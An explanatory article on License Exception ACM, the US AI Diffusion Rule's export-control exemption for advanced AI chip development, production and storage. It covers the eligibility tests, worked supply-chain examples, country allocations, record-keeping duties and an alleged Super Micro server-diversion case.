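# License Exception ACM: the AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for chip supply chains

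## Why a worldwide chip license needed an exemption for factories

License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) is a provision of US export-control law that lets companies move advanced AI chips without a license while developing, making and storing them, as long as the chips stay out of China and other arms-embargoed destinations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on civilian and dual-use goods, created ACM in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule, which required a license to send such chips anywhere in the world. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, never enforced it, and issued the formal rescission in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rescission covered most of the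 rule but left ACM in place, according to a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Licenses, exceptions and foreign-made chips

Most exports from the United States do not need permission from BIS under its Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter's duties depend largely on what BIS describes as five types of information: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and whether the exporter's conduct supports a forbidden project.

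BIS grants an export license for a particular transaction after a company applies for one. A license exception is a standing permission written into the EAR, so a company can ship without applying if it determines that the shipment meets the conditions. If it is wrong, it has exported without a required license and is liable.

Three kinds of transactions can require a license or a license exception. An export is a shipment of goods or a transmission of technical files out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country, so goods can need American permission without crossing a border.

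US jurisdiction also reaches chips that have never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad falls under the EAR if it meets two conditions. It must be the direct product of certain US technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. It must also be bound for a place or party that BIS has named. Until 2025, those places were a minority of the world's countries.

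### From China to every destination

BIS first controlled these chips in October 2022, when it began to require a license to send advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that set this requirement, also created a temporary general license for specific, limited manufacturing in China of items meant for use elsewhere, to reduce the short-term impact on the semiconductor supply chain.

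A year later, BIS (2023) extended the license requirement to three lists of countries: Country Groups D:1 (national-security concerns), D:4 (missile-technology concerns) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China), except for countries that were also on either of two lists of close partners. BIS would presume approval for most license applications for D:1 and D:4 countries. It would presume denial for D:5 countries and Macau, which these rules treat alike and which together make up the "arms-embargoed destinations".

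The 2023 rule also added a headquarters test. From 17 November 2023, a shipment needed a license if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered in an arms-embargoed destination, wherever the recipient was located (BIS, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). Without this test, a Chinese company could have bought chips through a subsidiary in a country on none of the lists.

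Advanced chips still moved freely to everyone else in most of the world, and the Diffusion Rule was meant to end that. BIS gave two main reasons: credible open-source reporting that Chinese companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries, and its wish to see where chips were going, to whom and for what. Its larger aim was to influence where the biggest clusters of chips, the ones that can train the most advanced AI models, would be located. The rule therefore required a license for any end user in any destination. BIS also rewrote the second half of the foreign direct product rule to match, replacing the list of country groups with the word "worldwide". Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

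The requirement applied to chips in entry 3A090.a of the control list. A chip falls there if it has a total processing performance (TPP) of 4800 or more, or a TPP of 1600 or more together with a "performance density" of at least 5.92. TPP measures raw computing power:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, added up over all its processing units. A multiply-accumulate, the basic step of neural-network arithmetic, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts this as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is working on. A chip that does 300 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 8-bit numbers scores 2 × 300 × 8 = 4800, which is just high enough to be controlled. If it does half as many on 16-bit numbers,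 it scores 4800 again, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting the speed at one precision rather than the other. If the scores differ, the highest one counts.

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, leaving out any part made with older, flat transistors. The second test covers small, dense chips. A chip with a TPP of 1600 has a density of at least 5.92 if its area is about 270 square millimeters or less, the size of a square roughly 16 millimeters on a side. Without this test, a buyer could get around the first one by wiring together many less powerful chips.

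Boards and computers have their own entry, 4A090.a, which covers a whole server if it contains even one qualifying chip. The license requirement also extended to related software and technology, so it applied to the supply chain before any chip was made.

### One chip, five moves

A license requirement of this kind applies to the movement of chips, and an advanced chip moves many times before anyone uses it. Several companies usually share the work of making it. The day after the Diffusion Rule appeared, BIS set further requirements for two of the types of company involved, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025): foundries, which fabricate chips that other firms have designed, and outsourced assembly and test companies, which package the chips and check that they work.

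Suppose an American company designs a chip above the 3A090.a threshold. The places below are invented, and none of the firms has ties to an arms-embargoed destination.

1. The designer sends its design files to a foundry in Taiwan. These are technology for producing a controlled chip, and they are leaving the United States, so this is an export.
2. The foundry prints the chips on silicon wafers and ships the wafers to a packaging firm in Malaysia, which cuts them up and mounts each chip in its housing. This is a reexport.
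3. The packaging firm passes the chips to a separate testing company down the road. They cross no border, but a different company now holds them for a different purpose, which makes this an in-country transfer.
4. The tested chips go to Mexico, where a contract manufacturer solders them onto boards and builds the boards into servers. This is another reexport, and what comes out at the far end is a controlled computer.
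5. The servers go to a distributor's warehouse in Poland to wait for a buyer. This is a third reexport.

None of the five moves needed a license under the 2023 controls on advanced chips, but the Diffusion Rule required some form of authorization for all five, even though they took place before the chip reached a customer. Real supply chains can be longer. The model compliance certificate that BIS published in 2023 gives the example of a company with ten affiliates in a multi-step supply chain.

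The Diffusion Rule contained other exceptions, but they were poorly suited to factories. The broadest, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, was for recipients located and headquartered in the United States or 18 partner destinations. Taiwan is on that list, so the first move might have qualified, but Malaysia, Mexico and Poland are not. Supply chains mostly work by sending chips on, yet the owner of the chips also had to certify that it would not send them to anyone outside the listed destinations without BIS's authorization.

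A second exception, Low Processing Performance, let each recipient have up to 26,900,000 TPP a year. That is about 5,600 chips at the 4800 threshold, or fewer if the chips are faster. The exception excluded shipments through distributors and all in-country transfers, so it would not have covered the third move at any quantity. The "validated end user" program, a form of advance approval, was for data centers.

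Without the exemption, shipments to factories would have needed individual licenses. BIS wanted a purchase order or an equivalent firm contract with each application, and the licenses would generally have run for one year. Licensed chips would also have counted against the ceiling on computing power that the rule set for most countries. A packaging plant in Malaysia could have used up part of the country's allowance on chips that were only passing through.

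BIS gives its reason for ACM in one sentence of the rule's preamble, which says the exception "is intended to minimize the impact of this rule on supply chains". The press release, BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), gives much the same explanation. This reason follows from how the rule was built. BIS was worried about large clusters of working chips, but the license requirement applied to every shipment regardless of its purpose, including untested chips bound for a packaging line. ACM lifted the requirement for development, production and storage, but not for training AI models.

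The exemption fits less well with BIS's other concern, diversion. Finished servers in a warehouse are about as easy to divert as servers on their way to a customer, and BIS wrote that some risk of theft or diversion exists even with a validated recipient in an allied country. By exempting factories and warehouses, BIS accepted some of that risk to keep production moving, which helps explain why it set conditions on who could receive the chips and how companies had to count them.

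### The temporary license that came first

In its press release, BIS described ACM as building on "the Temporary General License from October 2023 rule". ACM shares that license's purpose, but the two permissions barely overlap geographically.

BIS created the Temporary General License (TGL) in response to the 2023 widening of the controls, and it applied in the places that the widening had closed off. It let companies send advanced chips and related items to or within the D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries for integration, assembly, inspection, testing, quality assurance and distribution. The recipient had to pass the headquarters test, and the finished items had to be for use outside all three country groups by companies that passed the same test. Companies could not use the TGL for "indigenous" production, meaning work done at the direction of a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent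 in an arms-embargoed destination. The TGL also did not lift the separate restrictions on blacklisted companies or military users.

The TGL therefore covered factories inside China, provided that foreign companies ran them. For example, a testing plant near Shanghai with a Taiwanese or American parent could receive advanced chips, test them and ship them to customers in Germany without an individual license. A Chinese-owned plant would have needed an individual license to do the same.

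*Revision BIS License Type C65* (2024), a notice to exporters about the code for this license on customs filings, describes the TGL slightly differently, as covering China and Macau and as also excluding companies headquartered in D:1 countries. It refers readers to the General Order in the EAR for the full terms, and the 2023 text of that order is broader than the notice's description.

BIS's *License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM)*, by contrast, bars shipments to Macau and to any D:5 (arms-embargoed) country, whoever owns the factory, and allows them everywhere else. Both permissions could apply only in D:1 or D:4 countries that are not also arms-embargoed.

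| | TGL (October 2023) | ACM (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the work could happen | D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries, including China | Anywhere except D:5 countries and Macau |
| Foreign-owned factory in China | Covered | Not covered |
| Activities | Integration, assembly, inspection, testing, quality assurance, distribution | Development, production, storage |
| Where final customers could be | Outside D:1, D:4 and D:5 | Outside D:5 and Macau |
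| Expiry for advanced chips | 31 December 2025 | None |

ACM also covers more activities than the TGL, which covered the later stages of manufacturing, from assembly onward. ACM's "development" and "production" include design work and fabrication too. The worldwide license requirement made this necessary, because a permission confined to the D groups would not have helped with the first two moves in the example above, sending the design files to Taiwan and the wafers to Malaysia.

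The foreign-owned plant in China fared worse under the change, because BIS had set the TGL for advanced chips to expire at the end of 2025 and ACM gave the plant no replacement. The TGL lasts a year longer for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. BIS added this memory to the TGL in December 2024, and *Revision BIS License Type C65* gives its end date as 31 December 2026.

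## What the exception allowed, and to whom

The Diffusion Rule's other two new exceptions require a signed certificate from the recipient, but ACM leaves the company shipping the goods to judge whether the shipment qualifies. Under BIS's *License Exceptions*, the part of the EAR that contains ACM, anyone who uses an exception certifies by doing so that the shipment meets the exception's conditions. To use ACM on a US export filing, the company enters "ACM" and the item's control-list number.

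Under paragraphs (a) to (d) of section 740.28, a shipment has to pass five tests. They cover the item, the recipient, the recipient's location and headquarters, the purpose of the shipment and the destination of the finished goods. Some general limits also apply. For example, a company cannot use any exception if a party to the transaction is on BIS's Unverified List, and BIS can stop a shipment at any stage.

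### The item

Paragraph (b) lists the control-list entries that qualify. They include the advanced chips of 3A090.a, the somewhat weaker chips of 3A090.b, high-bandwidth memory, the boards and computers of 4A090, and the related software and technology. The list also includes several entries ending in ".z", which cover products that belong elsewhere on the control list, for instance because they perform encryption, but that contain a chip of this class or match its performance. ACM can therefore cover a design file, a packaged chip and a finished server.

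Chipmaking machines are not on the list, so a company cannot use ACM to send a lithography machine to the same factory. The list also omits entry 4E091, which the Diffusion Rule created for the weights of the most advanced AI models. Weights are the numerical values that a model learns in training.

Under the version of ACM that BIS published on 15 January 2025, every 3A090.a chip qualified, regardless of who designed it. BIS changed this the next day in its rule on due diligence for foundries and packaging companies. Since then, a 3A090.a chip has qualified only if it comes from an "approved" or "authorized" designer. The same condition applies to certain comparable chips in the encryption entries.

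An approved designer is a company that BIS names in a supplement to the EAR. BIS began with 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google's parent company Alphabet, Boeing and Sony. A committee of several US agencies chose them based on factors such as each company's compliance record, its history of buying advanced chips and its ability to prevent misuse and diversion. Other designers can apply but must agree to on-site reviews by US officials.

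An authorized designer does not need to be on that list. Until 13 April 2026, it had to meet three criteria:

- Its headquarters were in Taiwan or in a country in Group A:1 or A:5, two lists of US export-control partners.
- It was not located in an arms-embargoed destination and had no ultimate parent there.
- It had agreed to give its foundry certain information, which the foundry would report to BIS every quarter.

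The quarterly report includes the number of chips sold and a vetting form. The form has questions about, for example, whether the designer lacks a website, shares an address with a military facility or is paying more than the market price.

BIS wrote the amendment to narrow this route after 13 April 2026. From then on, an authorized designer must also have applied for approved status, and its authorized status ends 180 days after it applies. A company that applied on 14 April 2026 would have had until 11 October to get onto the approved list.

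The amendment addresses the risk that a designer will lie to its foundry. Suppose a shell company working for a Chinese buyer orders chips and describes them as falling below the control threshold. The foundry may have trouble checking this, because its contract may forbid it to analyze the design file, and BIS notes that performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. Another company may also later package the silicon into a product that exceeds the threshold. BIS wrote that the risk of such misrepresentation "is not hypothetical", citing persistent efforts to evade its controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

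BIS responded by requiring foundries and packaging companies to presume that a logic chip they ship falls under 3A090.a if it was made with a 16/14-nanometer or finer process, or with non-planar transistors. The company can rebut the presumption with a datasheet from an approved or authorized designer. It can also use a statement that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, if the statement comes from a foundry that packaged the chip itself outside the arms-embargoed destinations, or from a packaging company on a second approved list.

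This presumption makes ACM's designer condition much stricter. If an unvetted designer orders a large chip, the foundry must treat it as a 3A090.a chip, which ACM does not cover when the designer is unvetted. The foundry therefore needs another authorization, normally a license, even to send the chip to a packaging plant in Malaysia.

The condition applies to the chips on the list but not to the 4A090 computers or the design files. Read literally, paragraph (b) lets an unvetted company send its design to a foundry under ACM, although the foundry could not then use ACM to ship the chips. That fits BIS's explanation that the changes mainly concern foundries shipping chips to designers and packaging companies.

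### The recipient

The recipient must be a "private sector end user". Paragraph (d) defines this as either of the following:

- an individual who is not acting on behalf of any government other than that of the United States
- a commercial firm that no government other than that of the United States wholly owns or otherwise controls

The term "private sector end user" is slightly confusing, because BIS generally defines an end-user as the person abroad who receives and "ultimately uses" the item, and excludes intermediaries. A packaging plant does not ultimately use the chips it packages. In ACM, however, the term must mean the company doing the work, since paragraph (a) refers separately to the "ultimate end user", who receives the goods afterwards. The private-sector condition applies only to the first of these, so a government agency could be the eventual customer, although the delivery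 to it would need its own authorization.

If a government holds 20% of a packaging firm's shares and private investors hold the rest, the government does not wholly own the firm, so the result depends on whether the government "otherwise" controls it. With a passive 20% stake, the firm would very probably pass, though this is an inference because paragraph (d) sets no percentage and does not define control. If the government could also appoint most of the directors, the firm would probably fail despite the small shareholding.

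Now suppose a state investment fund owns 60% of the firm and chooses its board. The firm fails the test if control by the fund counts as control by the government. Treating the two as the same is also an inference, but a fairly safe one, because otherwise any government could satisfy the test by putting its shares into a fund. A plant controlled by a friendly government, such as Japan's, would fail too.

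The definition is less clear about corporate groups. It describes a commercial firm as "including its subsidiary and parent firms, and other subsidiaries of the same parent". This could mean that a private firm's affiliates qualify along with it, or that government control of any affiliate disqualifies the whole group. Under the second reading, a private electronics group could lose access to ACM because of one state-controlled joint venture. A group in this position would have reason to ask BIS before shipping.

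### Location and headquarters

Paragraph (c) rules out any shipment to a destination under an arms embargo. It also applies the headquarters test to the ultimate consignee, the shipment's intended final recipient.

A shipment therefore does not qualify for the exception if an intermediary, such as a Malaysian freight company, accepts the chips for a Chinese-owned factory next door. Adding a holding company does not help either, because a Malaysian factory owned by a Singaporean company, itself owned by a company in Shenzhen, has a Chinese ultimate parent.

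Paragraph (c) concerns parent companies, so it does not appear to exclude a factory with a Malaysian parent and a 10% Chinese investor.

The headquarters test and the private-sector test exclude different companies. A privately owned Chinese manufacturer with a plant in Malaysia is a private sector end user but fails the headquarters test. A manufacturer controlled by the government of Singapore passes the headquarters test but is not a private sector end user.

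### The purpose

ACM permits three purposes: "development", "production" and storage. The first two have definitions that apply throughout the EAR. BIS defines development as all stages before serial production, such as design research, layouts, pilot production, and the assembly and testing of prototypes. Production means all production stages, including manufacture, integration, assembly, inspection, testing and quality assurance. Storage, under paragraph (a), means keeping items in a warehouse or similar facility before they go to the ultimate end user.

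The work must also concern items on ACM's own list, which does not include AI model weights. Developing a model therefore does not count as "development" for the purposes of ACM, even though an AI company might naturally use that word for it.

BIS states in the preamble to the Diffusion Rule that a company may not use ACM if the "ultimate end use" is training an AI model, or any other activity unrelated to developing, producing or storing eligible items. Section 740.28 itself lists only the permitted purposes and does not mention AI training.

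This makes no difference for ordinary AI training, because an exception authorizes only what it describes, and training a chatbot is not development, production or storage of chips. For the same reason, the exception does not cover running a finished model for customers, though the preamble does not mention that use by name.

The difference matters when training is part of making chips, because a preamble can help interpret a regulation but is not part of its text. A company that trains a model to help lay out its next chip could argue that this is "development" under section 740.28. BIS could reply that the preamble rules out training. The company could answer that the preamble refers to the "ultimate" end use, which here is chip design, though it could not be sure of winning. BIS put an explicit restriction on training into the text of the neighboring exception, Artificial Intelligence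 Authorization, which suggests that it could have done the same here. But that exception allows recipients to use the chips for general purposes, so an explicit restriction was more necessary there than in ACM.

Three cases show how the purpose test might work in practice.

Server factories often do burn-in testing, running new machines at full load for hours or days so that weak parts fail before delivery. The exception allows this because the definition of production includes testing and quality assurance. Some factories might use a short AI training run as the load. The exception probably allows that too if the purpose is to test the hardware and the factory discards the model, but this is an inference. A factory that kept and used the model would have a much weaker case.

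**Using advanced chips to design new ones.** Suppose a chip company installs a cluster of advanced chips to simulate its next product. If that product will be an eligible item, the work looks like development, and the preamble supports this by accepting development as an ultimate end use. But paragraph (a) refers to work done "prior to" sending items on to the ultimate end user. If that phrase applies to development as well as storage, ACM covers only chips that are passing through, and the design company is keeping these. Perhaps the better reading is that the company qualifies, but this is an inference from ambiguous wording, and a careful company would ask BIS for an advisory opinion. If the new product is an ordinary phone chip below the thresholds, the company does not qualify, because it is not developing an eligible item.

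The preamble and the list of permitted purposes both bar a factory owner from connecting finished servers in its warehouse and training a model on them before the customer collects them. Even if the servers arrived lawfully for production or storage, changing their end use within a country is itself an in-country transfer. This implies that the owner needs a new authorization when the training begins, even though the servers have not moved. The records that ACM requires would not necessarily reveal the breach, because they count items entering and leaving the building.

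### The destination of the finished goods

Finally, the items must be "ultimately destined to customers outside of" the arms-embargoed destinations. A shipment to an acceptable factory can therefore fail to qualify because of where the factory's products will go.

Paragraph (a) does not require the exporter to name a customer, which matters for companies that build stock before they have orders. The final customer must be in a permitted place but, unlike under the TGL, does not have to pass the headquarters test. On a literal reading, servers meant for a Chinese company's data center in Indonesia could pass through a Malaysian factory under ACM. The factory would still need a license to deliver them, because the license requirement for advanced chips has its own headquarters test.

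The condition ends with "unless otherwise authorized", which seems to cover sales to arms-embargoed destinations that BIS has separately licensed. The manufacturing steps for such a sale could then go ahead under ACM instead of each needing its own license.

### A server factory in Malaysia

Suppose an American company on the approved list designs a chip with a TPP of 8,000. A foundry in Taiwan makes the chips, arranges their packaging there, and sends them to a server factory in Penang, Malaysia. A Malaysian family owns the factory, which will build the chips into servers for a customer in Japan.

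The foundry is the party shipping the chips, so it has to work through the tests:

1. **Item.** A TPP of 8,000 is above 4800, so the chip falls under 3A090.a. Its designer is on the approved list, so it qualifies.
2. **Recipient.** The factory is a commercial firm, and no government controls it.
3. **Location and headquarters.** The factory and its owners are in Malaysia, which is not an arms-embargoed destination.
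4. **Purpose.** Mounting chips on boards, building servers and testing them are all production.
5. **Destination of the finished goods.** The customer is in Japan.

The foundry can ship without a license. The table changes one fact at a time and gives BIS's January 2025 policy on license applications in each case.

| Changed fact | Test failed | License policy in the Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|
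| The factory's ultimate parent is in China | Headquarters | Presumption of denial |
| A Malaysian state fund controls the factory | Recipient | Presumption of approval until Malaysia reaches its country allocation, then denial |
| The same family's factory is in China | Location | Presumption of denial |
| The customer for the servers is in China | Destination of the finished goods | Presumption of denial for the sale to China |

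These policies don't show how BIS would treat an application today. BIS changed its approach to some chips in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) and has since rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule.

The same factory would not qualify for the exception if it had a Chinese parent, even if its staff, equipment and products were identical. The underlying license requirement has also been most durable in this case. *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, a 2026 notice from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, advises exporters to keep seeking licenses for companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in arms-embargoed destinations, unless an exception applies.

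Failing the test would have hurt the state-controlled factory less. BIS would have presumed approval of its license application, at least at first, so the main effects would have been the delay and paperwork of applying and the use of part of Malaysia's allocation.

Moving the factory to China makes its ownership irrelevant, whereas under the TGL a foreign-owned plant there could qualify.

If the factory's customer is in China, the foundry cannot use ACM even to send the chips to the factory in Penang, although the factory itself is unchanged. If the factory has customers in both Japan and China, the natural reading is that only the chips for Japan qualify. The foundry would then need to know, before shipping, how many chips were for each country.

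## How chips were counted and what happened when they left the factory

One busy server factory can handle more computing power in a year than the Diffusion Rule let most countries install in three years. The rule gave each country the same allocation, a total of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 through 2027, unless the country was arms-embargoed or one of the 18 partner destinations.

Nvidia's H100, which many companies use to train AI models, gives a sense of how many chips that is. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives a TPP of 15,840 for the H100's successor, the H200. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* notes that the two chips have the same processing performance, so the H100's TPP is also 15,840.

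790,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 49,900 chips

A factory that builds 100,000 H100s into servers each year handles 1.584 billion TPP, about twice the allocation. BIS could raise a country's allocation by up to 100% if its government gave assurances about protecting the chips, but one year's work at this factory would have used up even the doubled allocation without adding any data centers in the country.

BIS did not count ACM shipments toward a country's allocation. The preamble gives no separate reason, but the exclusion fits BIS's description of the allocation as an "installed base", since chips on a packaging line are not installed anywhere. It also fits how BIS tracked each country's total, which was to add up the TPP of the chips it had licensed for that country since the start of 2025. Shipments under a license exception have no license, so they add nothing to that total.

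The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the trade group for US chipmakers, objected in its comments on the rule that BIS would count the same chips repeatedly. In its hypothetical production flow, chips with a real capacity of 0.9 million TPP added 2.7 million TPP to countries' totals, because they counted toward the total of each country they passed through. It warned that countries with foundries and packaging plants would exceed their allocations as a result.

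The objection fails for ACM shipments, whose exclusion the association did not address in that passage, but it is fair for licensed shipments. An unvetted designer's chips would have needed a license even to reach a packaging plant in Malaysia, so their TPP would have counted toward Malaysia's total. The association added that the foundry might not know what TPP to put on the application, because BIS does not let it rely on such a designer's specifications.

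BIS wrote that chips would stop counting after "relocation" or "resale", which might have corrected the totals later. But its formula only adds up licenses and has no step for subtracting chips that have left.

### Records instead of a quota

ACM requires companies to keep records instead of limiting how much they ship. Under paragraph (e) of BIS's *§ 740.28 License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM)* (2025), companies that ship under the exception must be able to account for the number of controlled items that enter and leave each facility. They should update these records at least every six months.

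Suppose a server factory receives 10,000 H100s in half a year. It ships 1,200 servers with eight chips each, scraps 150 chips that fail testing and has 250 left in stock. Every chip is accounted for, because 9,600 + 150 + 250 = 10,000. If the factory can find only 50 chips in stock, 200 are missing. Paragraph (e) refers only to the number of items, so the company has to work out how to match incoming chips with outgoing servers and how to record scrap.

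The duty falls on whoever ships the goods. A Taiwanese foundry that supplies another company's factory in Penang therefore needs the factory to report what has left, probably under a clause in their contract. If the factory sends goods on under ACM, it has the same duty for the next facility.

Paragraph (e) does not require a company to send its records to BIS. The EAR's general five-year record-keeping rule still applies, so BIS could ask for the records later.

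The Diffusion Rule's other two new exceptions, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) and Low Processing Performance (LPP), gave BIS more information. The table converts their TPP thresholds into H100s.

| | ACM | AIA | LPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Private-sector factory, developer or warehouse | Company located and headquartered in the partner destinations or the United States | Almost any buyer without ties to an arms-embargoed destination |
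| Volume limit | None | None | 26,900,000 TPP per recipient per year (about 1,700 H100s) |
| Recipient's certificate | None | Once, before the first shipment | Before use, confirming that the recipient is within the limit |
| Reports to BIS | None | The certificate, if the recipient's total reaches 253,000,000 TPP (about 16,000 H100s) | The certificate within 30 days, and advance notice of any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP (about 200 H100s) |
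| Ongoing records or notices | Item counts for each facility, at least every six months | Written notice to the recipient with each shipment | Recipient tells BIS when it reaches the limit |

An exporter using LPP had to notify BIS before sending about 200 H100s to a university, while a company using ACM could send 100,000 to a factory without notifying it. This is probably because the university would run its chips, so LPP was the last check before they were used. Chips in a factory needed another authorization before they could go to a customer.

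The US government does have records of some ACM shipments. In *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C73* (2025), a notice to exporters, BIS gave ACM the code C74 on the electronic declarations that companies file for exports from the United States. The filing system accepts C74 only with certain control-list numbers and for countries that are not under an arms embargo. These checks catch some mistakes, but the control-list number and country do not show who owns the factory or where its products will go.

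The code also leaves most of a foreign supply chain unrecorded. The chip in the earlier example makes five moves before it is sold, and probably none of them would produce a C74 entry. The first is an electronic transfer, which these declarations generally do not cover, and the other four begin abroad.

### Getting the servers to a customer

Under the Diffusion Rule, the available route for the final delivery depended on the customer.

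| Customer | Route | Counted against the country allocation? |
|---|---|---|
| Located and headquartered in the partner destinations | AIA | No |
| Small buyer elsewhere, outside the arms-embargoed destinations | LPP | No |
| Data-center operator that BIS had approved in advance | Validated end user | No |
| Other buyer located and headquartered outside both the partner and the arms-embargoed destinations | License, with a presumption of approval until the allocation ran out | Yes |
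| Buyer located or headquartered in an arms-embargoed destination | License, with a presumption of denial | No allocation |

Suppose the Penang factory had finished a batch of H100 servers. It could have delivered them to a Japanese company in Japan under AIA. A Thai university could have received 1,000 chips, or 15.84 million TPP, under LPP if it bought them directly from the factory. A Thai cloud company that wanted 10,000 chips would have needed a license, and its order would have used a fifth of Thailand's allocation.

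A buyer in Malaysia would have faced stricter rules than the Thai university. LPP excluded in-country transfers, including deliveries within Malaysia, so even one server would have needed a license unless the buyer was a validated end user. The chips would then have counted against Malaysia's allocation for the first time, although they had been in the country for months.

The validated end user program had much higher limits. A company headquartered in a partner destination could apply for "universal" status, which would let it build data centers in most of the world. It could put up to 25% of its AI computing power outside the partner destinations, and up to 7% in any one country outside them. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total AI computing power in the United States.

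Other companies could seek "national" status, which had a separate ceiling for each company in each country. That ceiling rose to 5.064 billion TPP in 2027, or about 320,000 H100s. One approved company could therefore have installed more than six times a country's allocation without drawing on that allocation.

ACM does not require a named customer, so the factory could start work before it had any of these authorizations. This was a commercial risk, because if Thailand's allocation ran out while the factory was building the cloud company's servers, the factory could store them but probably not deliver them. Section 740.28 sets no time limit on storage, so a country could also accumulate a large stock of finished servers that BIS's total did not include.

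### What a six-monthly count can catch

The count is best at catching simple losses, such as an employee stealing chips from a packaging plant. It also gives investigators a figure to compare with invoices and customs records. But a thief may have months before the next update, and could record good chips as scrap. Paragraph (e) also does not require serial numbers, so the totals can match even if someone has swapped the goods.

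It is less useful when the buyer itself diverts the chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the American server manufacturer Super Micro Computer with conspiring to divert servers to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarizes the indictment, which alleges that the manufacturer assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and then delivered them to "Company-1", a company in Southeast Asia. Company-1 allegedly had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. It bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025.

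*Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty, the third defendant has not appeared in court, and the company is not a defendant.

The case is a useful test of the idea behind the count, although it did not involve ACM. If the allegations are right, the servers left the lawful supply chain after delivery to Company-1. A count at the factory or in Taiwan would have found none missing, since every server that came in went out to a customer that had ordered it.

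A count at Company-1's warehouses might not have helped much either. Prosecutors allege that the defendants staged thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas, for the manufacturer's auditors. Before a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Someone counting boxes would have found the right number, so switching on a few of the machines would have been a better test.

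A company that updates its records twice a year could also learn of a diversion months too late. Prosecutors say the scheme diverted at least $510 million worth of servers between late April and mid-May 2025.

The authorization for the final delivery would probably have been the stronger safeguard. No Southeast Asian country was among the partner destinations, and Company-1's orders were far too large for LPP. The company would have needed validated status or licenses, so BIS could have examined it before the servers shipped. The country allocation might also have limited the sales. If an eight-chip H100 server costs $300,000 (an assumption, not a figure from the case), $2.5 billion buys about 67,000 chips, well above the allocation of roughly 50,000.

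BIS could still have been deceived. The defendants also allegedly produced false leases suggesting Company-1 had enough data-center space for its purchases, and two of them allegedly worked to lift holds that the manufacturer's compliance team had placed on shipments, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). These allegations matter for ACM because it leaves the records with the companies themselves. Taiwanese prosecutors have also charged company insiders, with one person from Nvidia and two from Super Micro among nine charged over server exports to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026).

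The count also cannot detect when a designer lies to its foundry, the risk behind ACM's designer condition. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of chips that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC made and that ended up with Huawei. In such a case, the chips will reach the wrong buyer even if every factory on the route keeps accurate records.

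### Comments on ACM's design

Export-control analysts seem to have written little about ACM. Law firms mostly summarized its terms, as Morrison Foerster did in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Semiconductor Industry Association offered the most specific criticism, calling the exception "too limited" and making two complaints. BIS does not appear to have published a reply to either.

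First, ACM leaves out maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishment. The EAR classes these as "use", so they are neither "development" nor "production". If a customer in Thailand had sent a faulty server back to Penang, the factory that built and tested it under ACM could not have received it for repair under the same exception. Another exception, for servicing and replacement parts, might have applied, but otherwise the shipment would have needed a license.

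This complaint seems well founded, since repairing a server adds no computing power to the world and the same factory may do both jobs. BIS may have been concerned that someone could explain a missing server by saying it had been sent away for repair, but it did not give that reason. It could have allowed repairs and required the factory to match the serial numbers of servers coming in and going out.

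The association's second complaint was that companies must keep ACM's records even when goods move between a parent, its subsidiaries and their sister companies. It called this unnecessary and noted that the exception for encryption products has no such requirement. This argument is weaker than its first, although the requirement does burden a group with many plants. ACM has no certificate, volume limit or regular report, so the count is the main safeguard specific to ACM once the goods are moving. Without it, a large group could move chips through several countries with only its ordinary business and export records to show where they had gone.

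## What happened after the May 2025 announcement

The Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, and the head of BIS told enforcement staff not to enforce it.

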